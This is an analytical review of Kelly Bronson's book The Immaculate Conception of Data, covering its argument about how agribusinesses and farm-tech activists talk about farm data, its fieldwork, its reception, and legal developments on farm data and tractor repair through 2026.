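# Kelly Bronson's The Immaculate Conception of Data (2022): argument, evidence and reception

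## What is the book about, and what research does it rest on?

*The Immaculate Conception of Data: Agribusiness, Activists, and Their Shared Politics of the Future* is a book by Kelly Bronson, a sociologist at the University of Ottawa. McGill-Queen's University Press published the 224-page book in August 2022. Bronson argues that agribusinesses (the large companies that sell farmers machinery, seed and chemicals) and the activists who oppose them both describe farm data as something raw that nobody made and that can change farming by itself. She calls this way of speaking the immaculate conception of data and argues that it hides the companies that collect and profit from the data.

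The book has five chapters. Sullivan (2023), in a review also titled *The immaculate conception of data*, describes the first as a short introduction on how farm suppliers have come to resemble technology companies. The second covers the future that agribusinesses and their farmer customers imagine, the third covers the future that activists hope to build with data, and the last two cover the immaculate conception of data and its politics. Strömberg's (2023) review, *“Flawless” data*, fits this order. It links chapter 1 to the question of why Google and Microsoft have moved into food, chapter 2 to whether digital farming is a revolution or the old business speeded up, chapter 3 to whether it can suit small-scale farming, and chapter 5 to whether farmers can access the data they supply.

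### How farm data travel

Precision agriculture uses sensors, satellite images and software to guide where and when farmers plant, water, fertilise or spray. Gugganig and Bronson write in *Perspective*, a textbook chapter on digital agriculture, that farmers have practised it for about two decades. Satellite steering is a simple example. A farmer on the Canadian Prairies, whom they call Dan, explained that it pays on a farm like his because small savings add up. Without it, he said, a driver may overlap each pass by two feet. With a 60-foot seeder, for example, the farmer would then sow about 3 per cent of the land twice, wasting about 100 acres' worth of seed on a 3,000-acre farm but only one acre's worth on a 30-acre farm.

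Newer systems also send the readings off the farm. Bronson described how this works in ETC Group's *The “Immaculate Conception of Data”* (2023), a podcast interview with an organisation that campaigns against corporate control of food. A tractor crossing a canola field might measure soil moisture, for example. It starts recording when somebody opens the cab door, so it sends the moisture reading along with its position, the driver's movements, and measurements of the crop and of the soil's acidity and chemistry. Gugganig and Bronson report that Monsanto, the seed and chemical company that Bayer bought in 2018, said one of its sensor products generated seven gigabytes of data per acre.

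The tractor streams all this to cloud servers that the company owns or rents. The company's data scientists combine the moisture reading with readings from other farms and data from other sources. Farmers Edge, a Canadian company, runs its own weather stations on participating farms. A company may get satellite images from a private operator such as Planet Labs, or use public data, which is often free. Machine-learning software, which finds statistical patterns in large bodies of data, then turns the combined data into maps and recommendations for the particular farm. The farmer's phone or tablet shows advice based partly on the moisture reading, such as when to seed or which patch of the field needs spraying.

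Farmers pay for the advice on top of the price of the machine that took the reading. In its introduction to the interview, ETC Group says that farmers must also follow the advice, but Bronson says only that they buy it.

Software of this kind is called a decision support system. In *Four reasons we should think twice about a data-driven approach*, Bronson uses the term for commercial platforms that help growers of commodity crops, such as corn, canola and soy, make decisions. To use one, a farmer has to accept a licence agreement, which sets what the company may do with the data. Bronson compares this to buying a mobile phone and having to use its software on somebody else's terms. Gugganig and Bronson write that John Deere's licences limit farmers' access to their own data and even keep them from repairing their tractors.

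These systems suit some kinds of farming better than others. Sullivan's article *Ag-tech, Agroecology, and the Politics of Alternative Farming Futures* (2023) describes agroecology as combining diverse crops, few bought inputs, and the knowledge of farmers and Indigenous people. An agroecological farmer might grow several crops in one field, plant cover crops to protect the soil, or rotate crops over more years. Bronson openly favours this kind of farming, and she judges digital tools largely by whether they would help it or crowd it out. Most sellers of the tools instead judge them by whether a large farm gets more crop from less fertiliser.

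### From seeds to data

Bronson was a laboratory scientist before she turned to the social effects of technology, and until 2015 she focused on genetically modified crops. In *From farm gate to server farm, harvesting a rich crop of data* (Lougheed, 2022), she said she had studied how these crops could be a good tool for farmers of a certain type and scale, and how the intellectual property around them created inequity. In 2015 a friend pointed out that the sector's big firms were investing in data. Monsanto had paid almost $1 billion in 2013 for Climate Corporation, which used machine learning to predict weather and other conditions that matter to farmers. Bronson said she had thought about big data as an internet user but had never connected it to agriculture.

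Seed companies had bound farmers through licences long before tractor makers did. Because of her earlier work on seeds, Bronson began her research for the book expecting contracts to matter as much as machines.

Bronson soon produced her first publications on big data in food and agriculture, both written with Irena Knezevic, a communication scholar at Carleton University. *Big Data in food and agriculture* appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2016. *Food studies scholars can no longer ignore the rise of big data*, an essay for colleagues who study food, appeared in April of the same year. For the essay, Bronson and Knezevic (2016) searched the academic literature and found no critical work, only a few articles on the value of big data to agribusiness, two case studies on using social media to learn what people like to eat, and one article on getting technical knowledge to remote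 farmers in the global South.

They were nearly right, but Carbonell's *The ethics of big data in big agriculture* (2016) had appeared on 31 March, too late for most literature searches. It dealt with the imbalance of power between farmers and companies like Monsanto. Sociologists had also written about precision farming before its data was called "big data". Wolf and Wood discussed it in a 1997 *Rural Sociology* paper whose title included the words "commodification of information".

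Bronson and Knezevic had already raised the book's questions in the essay. They asked what changes and what stays the same when farming comes to rely on large data systems, given that government researchers had been recording wheat yields, weather and soil conditions since the early twentieth century. Their answer was that the volume and speed of data had changed, so that both good advice and mistakes spread faster. They also asked who uses farm data and who gains, who decides what to collect, whether some kinds of farming produce knowledge that no app can capture, and how the companies' advertising shapes people's idea of a normal farm.

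The earlier paper also contains some of the answers. The authors granted that farmers could benefit, for example from better weather information, cheaper insurance based on satellite images, or apps that show current prices and so protect them against overcharging. But they expected corporate gains to exceed any benefit to farmers, and they predicted that the new tools would favour some farming systems over others. Bronson therefore had a view of agribusiness well before the book, and that part of its argument was not an unexpected finding from her fieldwork.

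Bronson (2019) first tested the prediction about favoured farming systems in *Looking through a responsible innovation lens at uneven engagements with digital farming*, an interview study of North American designers and engineers. The study looked "upstream", at how they choose which data to gather. She found that they held a narrow set of values about what good farming and good technology are. Their choices favoured large farms and commodity crops, because they concentrated on data about field crops and on mapping that organic growers could not use. This supports the book's thesis that people make data, since the data depended on the engineers' idea of a proper farm.

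Bronson opens the book with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data about Facebook users to aim political advertising at American voters in the 2016 presidential election. When the story broke in 2018, it fed public anger at the large internet companies, known as the "techlash". Bronson argues that nothing similar happened in agriculture, although companies such as John Deere and Monsanto had also begun to build their profits on data. She drew the same contrast in *The dangers of big data extend to farming* (2022), an article she wrote for The Conversation two months before the book came out. The reason, she told Lougheed, is that many people do not see these firms as technology companies.

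Another reason is probably that the harm Bronson describes is harder to turn into a headline. The Facebook scandal was about the privacy of personal data. Soil readings describe fields rather than people, and Bronson's fears about their misuse mostly concern market power. For example, a supplier that knows where pests are bad can work out which farmers need its product most and charge them more.

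By 2022, the general public may still have been almost completely silent about digital agriculture, and Bronson told Lougheed that critical scholarship on data had also stayed "largely silent on agriculture". Among researchers on food and farming, though, the claim of silence was out of date. By 2019 there was enough social science on digital agriculture for Klerkx, Jakku and Labarthe to publish a review of it, and Bronson's own articles were part of that literature.

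### The fieldwork

Bronson spent time with scientists at John Deere, Bayer/Monsanto and Farmers Edge, and with Canadian and US government scientists. She also talked to farmers who had bought the new systems. Most of her Canadian interviewees ran capital-intensive farms, as Sullivan notes, which is to be expected given who buys this equipment. She also joined activists called farm hackers, who build open-source tools and data platforms that anyone may use, inspect and change. They belonged to Farm Hack and the Gathering for Open Agricultural Technology in the United States, and to a group within a farming cooperative in Quebec.

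When it announced the book, the University of Ottawa called the account "richly ethnographic." In ethnographic research, the researcher goes where people work, watches them, and listens to how they talk among themselves. Bronson went to conventions on farm technology and on artificial intelligence more generally. Strömberg mentions scenes in huge tractors in corn fields and at AI conferences with an almost religious atmosphere.

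She also read the companies' websites and advertising, and above all their licence agreements and terms of use, which she compared from year to year to see where the wording had changed. The contracts are a useful check on the interviews, because a company scientist may not know what the legal department intends, or may not wish to discuss it. A new clause about passing data to third parties is evidence that the company wants to be able to do so, but not that it has done so.

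Bronson analysed her material by coding it, a standard method in qualitative research in which the researcher labels passages in notes, transcripts and documents by what they are about, then compares the passages that share a label. The coding changed the book. She had set out to compare an industrial model of digital farming with an activist one, expecting them to differ, and they did differ in the crops they served and in who could use the data. But she told ETC Group that she noticed people on both sides talking about data as if they had dropped from the sky only when she coded the material. She already had her view of agribusiness before the fieldwork, but she found the likeness between agribusiness and activists through it. That finding has some credibility because it goes against her own sympathies, which are with the activists.

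In the interviews she has given to ETC Group, Lougheed and the farm press, Bronson does not say how many people she interviewed for her research or when, and neither Sullivan nor Strömberg gives a number or dates. She has written that she spent years on the research, and the article on designers and engineers shows that some of her interviewing on the subject was complete by early 2019. A modest number of interviews would be enough to show that a way of speaking exists on both sides, but the missing information is a problem for any claim about how common that way of speaking is, or about what farmers in general think of the companies. The setting is also narrow. Legun, Blancaneaux and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion of The Immaculate Conception of Data by Kelly Bronson*, point out that the research is North American and that the activists were a select group.

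The companies limited what Bronson could learn. Trade secrecy law protects the proprietary algorithms that turn readings into advice, so she could not check how the software arrived at its advice or whether the advice was any good. Some of the scientists who build these systems would not speak to her, and some of the others did so only after she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. In *The way we talk about digital agriculture obscures interests behind it*, a Glacier FarmMedia interview for Canadian farm newspapers, she also said that legal mechanisms kept her from most of what she wanted to know about whose interests the data serve, and that people would not talk to her about it.

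The refusals do little to weaken Bronson's account of how people talk about data, because she heard the talk herself and much of it was public. They do much more to weaken her claims about what companies do with the data they obtain. Bronson told ETC Group that she has to be careful here because the uses are very hard to trace. For much of this she reasons from what social media companies have done with personal data, and from how seed and chemical suppliers have charged higher prices in regions that depend on them. Those are sensible grounds for suspicion, and her suspicions may well be right, but she inferred them without being able to examine the firms' systems.

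## What did Bronson find among agribusinesses and their customers?

### The farm the companies promise

In 2012, John Deere made a video about Terry, a farmer of the near future. In Glacier FarmMedia's retelling of Bronson's account, Terry's software uses readings from his machines to warn him of a storm and work out when he should irrigate. His tractor drives itself while he runs the farm from his living room. Bronson writes that most corporate data scientists expect software eventually to send its advice straight to the equipment, which will make small adjustments as it works.

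The companies promise that farmers like Terry will grow more and do less harm by putting water and chemicals only where the crop needs them. In her interview with ETC Group, Bronson called this the dominant vision of digital farming and said that the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization promote it too. Farms in this vision would still grow commodity crops for export.

Agribusinesses sell digital tools partly by promising farmers that they will out-compete their neighbours, which cannot work for everyone. Sullivan notes that Bronson draws on the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane's idea of the "technological treadmill". The first farmers to adopt a new technology earn more from it. When the rest follow, output rises and prices fall, and everyone has to keep buying new technology to stay in business. A digital tool can therefore raise yields without making most of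 its buyers richer.

Bayer's head of smart agriculture went further and said that information would one day replace inputs such as chemicals, and that the company would then make no money from them. Bronson wondered how Bayer would then survive as a supplier of inputs. It could, for example, charge by the acre for a healthy crop instead of by the litre for herbicide, and so profit from using less. But a soil scientist at a private company told her that precision did not mean fewer chemicals, only more precise use of them.

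Bronson also expects farm workers to lose much of their skill and become "machine minders", though she notes that crops such as tomatoes, green beans and leafy greens often still need human hands. McIntyre (2026), in *AI risks widening the gap between big and small farms*, reports that Environment Canada warned in a briefing note that widespread use of AI could erode the skills farmers learn by doing the work. Both are forecasts, and most farms have not reached that stage. In a Statistics Canada survey from the second quarter of 2026, only 4.5 per cent of firms in farming and related industries, such as forestry and fishing, reported using AI in production. Older tools such as satellite steering may not count as AI in that figure.

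### What the contracts and the software show

Bronson's best-supported findings come from licence agreements, terms of use and the advice the software gives. She found that companies had changed their terms over the years to allow them to pass data to third parties, for example from a machinery maker to a chemical company.

Bronson also found that the software's advice, which Bayer calls "prescriptions", suggested only the company's own chemicals. Sarah-Louise Ruder, who studies how people govern farm data, has seen much the same in Climate FieldView, Bayer's platform. In *Rethinking agricultural data through a justice lens*, a 2025 profile from UBC IRES, the environmental institute where she trained, she says the recommended products typically belong to the company that made the software. Her claim is weaker than Bronson's, but both show a clear conflict of interest. Whether the software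 recommends more chemical than a field needs is harder to tell, because the algorithms are secret.

The licences also discourage farmers from changing supplier. Bronson told ETC Group that Deere's system does not work with those of other input companies, so a farmer with ten years of field records in one system might have to start again in another. She also said that Deere and Monsanto had transferred data between them, so the obstacle is probably as much commercial as technical.

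She added that farmers cannot opt out by buying a different new tractor, because every new tractor is digital. There is now at least one exception. Be Giant's *Why Alberta farmers are suddenly demanding tractors they can fix themselves* (October 2026) describes Ursa Ag, an Alberta company that builds deliberately low-tech tractors without the usual software. They start at $129,900, while a fully equipped, computerised John Deere can cost more than $1 million, though this compares a basic model with a top one.

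Bronson told Glacier FarmMedia that farmers "are paying twice". According to the article, they pay for the use of their own data, and the companies can then sell the data sets for a further profit. Charging for advice based on a farmer's data is not unfair in itself. Farmers also pay laboratories to test their own soil, because the analysis takes work. The stronger complaint is that the company can sell the data without giving the farmer a share.

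### Does John Deere own the data?

Sullivan writes that John Deere, not the farmer, owns the data. ETC Group's introduction states that Deere owns the tractor too. The claim about the tractor is easier to assess, because a farmer can own the machine and still need a licence for the software in it.

Ownership of the data is less clear. Ferrell (2015), in *Big Data and Agriculture*, told a committee of the US Congress that farm data did not clearly fit within intellectual property law. If the law does not settle who owns a soil reading, the contract largely determines who may use it.

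The companies' published policies contradict Sullivan's claim. In 2014 Deere, Monsanto's Climate Corporation and several American farm organisations agreed on principles under which farmers own the information their farms generate. A University of Maryland summary lists further promises. Companies should get consent before collecting data and explain how they will use the data. Farmers should be able to retrieve their data for use in other systems, and companies should notify them before selling data and let them opt out.

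These promises are voluntary, and Bronson found that practice fell short of them. She told ETC Group that farmers had no good way to access their data. A few months before the companies agreed on the principles, Plume (2014) reported for Reuters, in *Despite concessions to U.S. farmers, Big Data giants still in control*, that Deere and Climate Corporation were making some of their sales promises legally binding, but that most data sellers kept final control over how the data were used. A farmer can thus formally own the data while the company holds a broad permission to use them. Bronson's findings from the contracts depend only on that permission, so they hold even if Sullivan is wrong about ownership.

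### What companies do with the data

Bronson knows less about how companies use these permissions. Someone in the industry told her that companies were selling data sets, and that the data would be valuable to insurers and especially to reinsurers, the firms that insure insurance companies. Her source was well placed to know, but this is one person's word, and Bronson gives no contract or price for such a sale. She is more careful than Sullivan's review, which presents the sale of farm data as an established fact.

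Bronson also said that reinsurers "bank on farmer misfortune", but an insurer has to pay out when crops fail. It gains by predicting losses better than its competitors, because it can then charge each farm a premium that matches its risk. This could raise premiums for a farm on a flood plain and lower them for one on safer ground.

Price discrimination is the most serious harm Bronson describes, and it has the weakest support. She writes that "we can only infer" what agribusiness might do with the data, and she argues from how suppliers set prices in the past. A researcher could test whether suppliers use farm data to raise prices by comparing what neighbouring farms pay for the same seed in the same season, when some share their data with the supplier and others do not. Without such price records, her claim is a plausible warning about what companies could do.

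The size of the companies makes the warning more serious. Bronson wrote in The Conversation that after merging with Monsanto, Bayer could get access to data from almost half of all farmers in North America. Machine-learning systems generally improve with more data, so a company that starts early and collects widely is hard for newcomers to catch up with.

### Farmers who trusted the company

Bronson expected farmers to be suspicious of companies that collect their data without paying for it, but the farmers she met who had bought the full systems were not. They saw themselves as busy managers of a business and were happy to leave the data to the company's experts. Many did not particularly want access to it. She put this down partly to relationships the companies had built over many years: "if you're a Deere man, you're a Deere man."

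These farmers worried about the government instead. One told Bronson he feared "big brother" and did not want officials to get the data. His fear makes sense from his position, because a regulator could use his fertiliser records to fine him, whereas a machinery company wants to keep him as a customer.

Ruder, by contrast, reported that farmers were uneasy about how both companies and governments collect and use their data. In *Agricultural data governance from the ground up*, Ruder and Wittman (2025) used 40 workshops, conferences and community dialogues across the Americas to study how farmers and food movements respond to the growing collection of farm data. Ruder, who has since become a postdoctoral fellow at Bronson's university, presented findings at AgSmart, an annual farm technology conference in Alberta. Industry representatives there did not like being cast as untrustworthy.

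Both findings can be right, because the two researchers listened to different people. Farmers who distrust Deere with their data are less likely to buy its full system, so Bronson was bound to meet fewer of them among its customers. Ruder's events probably attracted people who were already concerned about data. Finding out what farmers in general think would require a survey of a random sample that included those who had bought nothing.

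The studies agree about government, and also that many farmers think of themselves as business people. UBC IRES reports that families who run incorporated farms sometimes feel targeted when critics attack "corporate power". Campaigners for tighter rules on farm data therefore cannot assume farmers' support, particularly if the rules would give officials access to the data.

### Is data-driven farming more sustainable?

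Bronson does not entirely dismiss the hope that digital tools will make farming greener. She told ETC Group that there is some evidence that the tools raise yields, and a little evidence that using chemicals more precisely can reduce harm, for instance to groundwater. In her article on the data-driven approach, she raises reservations about bias, evidence, oversight and inequity.

Agribusinesses' software is biased towards commodity crops because the farms that grow them can pay for machines, chemicals and advice. Small farms are far more common worldwide and tend to be more biodiverse, but companies have little reason to build software for farmers who can't pay for it. The software might therefore give a canola grower good advice on saving fertiliser but give none to a farmer who grows ten crops together.

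Bronson writes that nobody has shown that digital technology does better than established agroecological methods such as cover crops. In the academic literature, she found more grand claims than field trials lasting several years. In such a trial, researchers could divide a canola field into strips, fertilise some according to the software and the others evenly, and measure the yield and the nitrate in the groundwater. That would show whether the software improves canola farming, but not whether a canola farm with software does less harm than a farm with diverse crops, which is what Bronson wants to know. Farmers could also combine the two approaches by using sensors on a field with cover crops.

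She reached this judgement around the time of the book, and newer trials may have made it outdated, most likely on the narrower question of whether software helps farmers use less fertiliser or spray.

Bronson's reservation about oversight is that trade secrecy, which had also limited her own research, stands in the way. This obstacle is real, but perhaps smaller than she suggests. Agronomists could follow the software's advice on a test plot and measure the results without seeing the code. They would need the code, or the company's internal records, to find out whether the company deliberately designed the software to favour profitable products.

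Finally, Bronson expects the technology to increase inequality, because companies profit from both the advice and the data sets, and because large farms can afford the tools. The Environment Canada note that McIntyre obtained also warned that AI could widen the gap between big and small farms. Bronson's criticisms reflect her view that farming needs a more radical change than the companies offer. She fears that money and enthusiasm for digital tools will entrench large-scale commodity farming. A reader could accept her evidence but think that this kind of farming will feed most people for decades anyway, and so still consider a modest cut in its chemical use well worthwhile.

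### The law in late 2026

In 2023 Bronson told ETC Group that companies largely policed themselves on farm data. She suggested that governments could use competition law to make companies' systems work together and to limit transfers of data between powerful suppliers. American regulators have since used competition law against Deere, but over repairs rather than data.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that it forced farmers to use authorised dealers for many repairs by giving only those dealers its full repair software. The FTC and five states announced a settlement in July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources its dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms. These resources will let them clear fault codes, reprogram electronic parts and restart a machine after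 an emissions-related shutdown.

The terms are in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), in which Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order needs a judge's signature to become law, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. A farmer could use it to clear a fault on a combine harvester. It also gives owners access to live and stored readings from the equipment, a small gain for data access. But it has no rules on crop or field data, so a farmer could not use it to stop Deere from sharing a harvest map. It also has no rules on selling data to third parties or on making Deere's platform work with rival ones.

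Deere also agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers who had paid dealers for repairs. The advocacy group Farm Action argues in *John Deere Settlement* (2026) that this is far less than the restrictions cost farmers. Lawyers' fees could take up to $45 million and litigation expenses another $6 million. The class has more than 200,000 members, so that would leave less than $240 each if everyone claimed, though claimants will get more if others don't claim. The settlement was still a proposal in September, and the deadline for claims is 31 December 2026.

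The FTC's order covers only equipment in the United States. Canada amended its Copyright Act in November 2024 to let people bypass digital locks to repair a product or make its software work with other products. This removes a legal risk for a farmer or mechanic who can get past the lock, but it does not require Deere to supply the tools.

Canada still has no law specific to farm data. When Bronson spoke in 2023, Parliament was considering a general privacy bill, C-27, which had no provisions on agriculture and never became law. The government introduced another, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*, described it as the Liberal government's third attempt to update the federal privacy law for businesses. In mid-September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*,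 reported that its fate would depend on the autumn session. Parliament Audit (2026), in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, expects it to take effect only around 2030 if it passes.

One part of the bill addresses a concern similar to Bronson's fear about prices. Stan (2026) reports in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* that the bill would restrict companies from using people's personal data to set the prices they pay. A seed company that raised prices where its sensors detected the most pests would be doing something similar with data about fields. Privacy law protects information about identifiable people, so the bill might help a farmer whose records are tied to him by name but would probably do little for an incorporated farm.

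## What is the "immaculate conception of data", and why do activists share it with agribusiness?

Bronson, quoted by Sullivan, defines the immaculate conception of data as the view of big data "as raw—or immaculately conceived and as powerful". The phrase "data-driven farming" hints at both ideas, because it leaves out the people who collect the data and implies that the data direct the farming.

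The name comes from the Catholic teaching that Mary was free of original sin from the moment of her conception. People often confuse this with the virgin birth, and Bronson's metaphor seems to draw on both. She told ETC Group that God and Mary have great power in the religious story because they can make something happen, and that she also wanted to capture this omnipotence. The doctrine is about purity, so the name fits the idea of raw data better than the idea of powerful data. Bronson also considered the title "Big data, big power", which would have conveyed power better than purity.

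Scholars had attacked the idea of raw data well before Bronson. Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how scientists keep records, called the phrase an oxymoron, and Gitelman and Jackson built their introduction to the essay collection *“Raw Data” Is an Oxymoron* (2013) around his remark. They argue that somebody has to decide what will count as data before anyone can collect it, so interpretation is involved from the start. An engineer measuring soil moisture, for example, has to choose how deep to put the probe, and different depths can give quite different readings in the same field. Gitelman and Jackson warn that enthusiasm for more data can turn into faith in their "neutrality and autonomy". They compare this faith to the way people admired early photographs as if light had drawn them, although a photographer had chosen where to stand and point the camera.

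They also thought hardly anyone would disagree. People still talk about raw data, even though the phrase contradicts itself. Bronson's concept is not entirely new, since the word "autonomy" already covers some of what she means by power. She adds a study of one industry in which opponents talk about data in the same way, an explanation of why people who know better keep doing so, and an account of who benefits.

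One participant in the book-club discussion by Legun and colleagues thought that the appeal of big data lies mostly in their volume, which seems to offer insights no one person could reach. A canola grower might trust advice because it draws on thousands of farms, while knowing that people designed the sensors. Pointing out the human work behind the data would do little to weaken that kind of trust.

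### A tactic rather than a belief

Bronson heard both company staff and activists describe data as "raw" or "untouched by the human", and the human as "simply a shepherd of" the data. Yet the same people showed her how hard they worked to produce usable data. They cleaned the data by finding and removing errors. For instance, when a combine harvester stops mid-row, its sensor may record a false yield that somebody has to delete. Scientists and farmers also checked the software's picture of the soil against the real soil, a check they call ground-truthing.

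Bronson concluded from this contradiction that nobody she met would seriously defend the idea that data simply come to be. She had at first taken the phrases for widespread jargon, but came to think that "it's tactical". People who present a technology as free of politics gain authority to speak for it, and their listeners are less likely to ask who collected the data and who makes money from them. Bronson therefore rejects "false consciousness", the Marxist term for people's misunderstanding of their own situation, as an explanation.

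Bronson finds the same tactic in speeches from the colonisation of North America, where politicians and promoters of technology presented the telegraph and the railway as powerful agents that would "civilise" the continent. The speeches show that the tactic is old, and Bronson says it won people over. It's harder to know how much support it won, since a railway also attracts support by moving grain cheaply.

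Bronson has stronger evidence that people talk about data this way today than that they do it as a tactic. Data scientists also use "raw data" as an ordinary technical term for readings that nobody has cleaned yet, and they can use it without denying that an engineer built the sensor. "Untouched by the human" is harder to explain away, but it may just be habit. A researcher could test whether the talk is a tactic by comparing how the same scientist talks to investors and to colleagues, since a tactic should appear mainly in front of investors. Bronson went to both conventions and workplaces, but she told ETC Group only about the contradiction between the talk and the work. Most of her argument requires only the more modest claim that such talk spreads because it wins money and support, whether or not anybody plans it.

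Some readers think the book is about sincere belief. The *Sociologia Ruralis* review calls it a necessary warning about "putting a blind faith in the promise of digitisation". Sullivan reports Bronson's view that the speakers are not duped, but she too writes of the framework's "blind faith in data". Showing the speakers where data come from would help if blind faith were the problem, but Bronson's scientists already know. The two readings are compatible only if the speakers use the talk and their audience believes it, as a company scientist and a farmer or minister might. Bronson's farmers who left their data to the company's experts don't quite show this, because they trusted Deere, which is different from thinking that nobody made the data.

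### The farm hackers

The activists in the book belong to several overlapping groups. Farm Hack runs an online library where farmers share designs for tools. It looks for the overlap between technological sovereignty and food sovereignty, the right of people to control their own food systems. The Gathering for Open Agricultural Technology, or GOAT, first met in May 2018. Its organisers told MOLD, a design magazine, that they wanted a place where people who build open-source farm technology could talk without explaining every acronym.

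farmOS is free software for keeping farm records. Mike Stenta, who had apprenticed on organic vegetable farms, created it in 2014. The Quebec group, Autoconstruction, belongs to CAPÉ, a cooperative for local and ecological agriculture. According to NFU, Canada's National Farmers Union, young ecological market gardeners founded the cooperative in 2013. CAPÉ (2017) put its membership at 200 and described Autoconstruction as tool-building for and by Quebec's producers.

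The American groups have some people in common. *The open farmer*, the software company Red Hat's profile of the Maine farmer and researcher Dorn Cox, names him as a co-founder of Farm Hack, GOAT and farmOS. The phrases these three groups share are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread way of speaking than they would be if the groups were unconnected.

The activists want data to support agroecology and local food rather than commodity crops for export. Their data-sharing rules also differ from the companies' licences. The developers state in farmOS's *Frequently Asked Questions* that users own the data they enter. A farmer can run the software on her own server or pay somebody to host it. Stenta told Salon (2019) that this keeps farmers independent, "because companies come and go". At the time, his company, Farmier, hosted the records of a couple of hundred farmers, and an unknown number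 hosted their own.

Open source does not mean that everyone can see a farm's records. The Organic Center's *Hack@Organic* says GOAT believes that data about the food system should be public. But Ankita Raturi, one of GOAT's founding organisers, told MOLD that not all data should be public, and that nobody is entitled to anyone else's data. Cox wanted farmers to control the data from their own farms, and wanted publicly funded data on weather, climate and soil to be open to all.

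### What goes into a compost record

To show how the activists' data differ, Bronson notes that farmOS can record compost piles and manure heaps, which the companies' systems have little reason to track. The example also shows how many decisions people make before a record exists.

Suppose a vegetable grower spreads compost on a bed. She first needs an entry for the compost. *Compost*, a guide to the first version of the farmOS software, describes one generic type that covers piles, long rows, worm compost and a liquid called compost tea, so the developers had decided to treat these as forms of one thing. She then records the spreading as an "input". farmOS's *Logs* lists fields for an input that include the time, place, method, source, lot number and purchase date. Lot number and purchase date suit a bag from a shop better than manure from her own cows.

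To record how much she used, she chooses a measure such as weight or volume, a unit and a type of material. Her choice matters later because wet compost weighs much more than the same volume of dry compost, so two beds that got equal volumes may have got quite different weights. The farmOS developers write in *Quantities* that quantities "do not exist on their own" and that the log supplies their context. They are describing database design, but their point is close to Bronson's view of data.

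The categories also reflect who wrote the software. When someone asked on the Farm Hack forum whether farmOS could handle livestock, the developer said it could not yet, and that the remaining job was to "define the different data types". The developer, who came from vegetable growing and had little experience with animals, suggested starting with records for feeding, breeding and milking. More types would mean more maintenance, so a single "Input" type covered them all. Manure and synthetic fertiliser therefore went into the same kind of record, and the farmer had to add the difference. An agroecologist might have separated them from the beginning. Open-source data depend on their makers' assumptions just as Deere's do, although farmers can read the farmOS discussion and propose changes.

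### Does shared language mean shared politics?

Bronson felt conflicted about criticising the activists, but she thinks their language puts them at "cross-purposes" with their own interests. Their case against agribusiness depends on asking who collects farm data, where the data go and who earns money from them. If they too talk as if nobody made the data, she argues, they discourage everyone from asking these questions. The effect must be mainly on their audience, because activists who use the language as a tactic still know that people make data.

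In *Setting data free*, Fairbairn and Kish (2023) describe how a movement's language can end up serving a different cause. They studied GODAN, an international initiative for open farm data with more than 1,000 member organisations, and analysed 21 publications by GODAN and its partners. GODAN opened its 2016 summit in New York with a film whose narrator said that the answer to hunger lay within existing data, a clear example of Bronson's "powerful" data. It also commissioned short films. One showed farmOS and a farmer on a homemade pedal-powered tractor. Another showed AgSpace, a British precision farming company, using open satellite data to help a capital-intensive farm raise its yields.

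Fairbairn and Kish write that the two projects have almost nothing in common apart from open data. A donor who watched both films could conclude that the projects served the same cause. This only partly supports Bronson's worry, because GODAN chose the pairing and the projects shared the word "open" rather than "raw".

The same study also gives a reason to doubt that people who use the same words share the same politics. Free software began in the 1980s as a movement against restrictive corporate copyrights. In the late 1990s some developers broke away and promoted "open source" as a practical way to make better software, and companies such as Google and IBM soon embraced it. The two camps shared code and much of their vocabulary, but they wanted different things. Fairbairn and Kish place Farm Hack and GOAT in the more radical tradition and GODAN in the market-friendly one.

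Activists and agribusiness both expect data to bring about the futures they want, but those futures differ, so the subtitle's "shared politics of the future" can suggest more agreement than there is. Strömberg quotes Bronson's phrase "a powerful sociotechnical imaginary", meaning a widely shared picture of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring. One participant in the book club concluded that the activists share "the same utopia" as the companies, but Bronson told ETC Group that the activists' vision is "radically different" in the kind of farming it would support.

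Another participant objected that the two sides differ in which data they value and how they value them. This difference is also political, because the choice of data limits which farms the software can help. Software that records only fertiliser, for example, can't show a grower whether her compost is working.

In the MOLD interview, Raturi said that people should be able to "look under the hood" of a sensor and see how it collects and structures data. Cox said that tools are political, and that a $60,000 spectrometer reflects an assumption about who gets to do research. Both treat data as the product of human choices. But Cox also hoped that technology would become more invisible, and said that "the more we know, the less we actually need in the field". That sounds a little like Bayer's forecast that information would replace inputs, though Cox may only have meant that shared knowledge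 has to be condensed for use on a particular farm. The two organisers resemble the companies much more in their optimism about data than in any belief that data are raw. Two people in one magazine can't refute what Bronson heard in years of fieldwork, but they show that activists can be enthusiastic about data while recognising that people make them.

farmOS's rules on ownership point the same way, since its developers evidently asked who should control the data. Bronson's warning applies better to the data that activists want to make public. Bayer can also use open weather and soil data, and it has far more data scientists than a vegetable farm. Opening the data gives the grower something useful without changing who can gain most from them.

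Carolan (2022), in *Digitization as politics*, proposed judging digital farming platforms by what they do. His article came out a few months before Bronson's book and drew on interviews with farmers, farm labourers, activists, investors and engineers in several countries. He would judge data the same way, sorting them into "weak" and "strong" instead of small and big. One could ask, for example, whether a farmer can take her records with her when she leaves a platform, or whose products it recommends. farmOS and the commercial systems differ greatly on such questions, even if their makers talk about them in similar ways. Bronson could reply that talk affects which platforms get funded before they have done anything. That is plausible, and a study of grant applications and funders' decisions could test it.

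### Which activists?

Bronson told ETC Group that she "only spent time with farm activists who were excited about data systems already", and called this a bias in her research design. She had looked for critics at the outset but found few. This bias makes part of her finding unsurprising, because people excited about data will probably say that it can change farming. But it doesn't explain why they also called data raw, since someone can be excited about data and still describe it as something people make, as Raturi did.

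The choice matters more for claims about activists in general. A participant in the book club said that few people in alternative food movements are so keen on data and many others would be much more sceptical. Sullivan adds that Bronson's activists are often highly trained experts, and that Indigenous people and farm workers might well challenge the framework. She worries that a careless reader could conclude only "data-driven actors" can change a data-driven food system.

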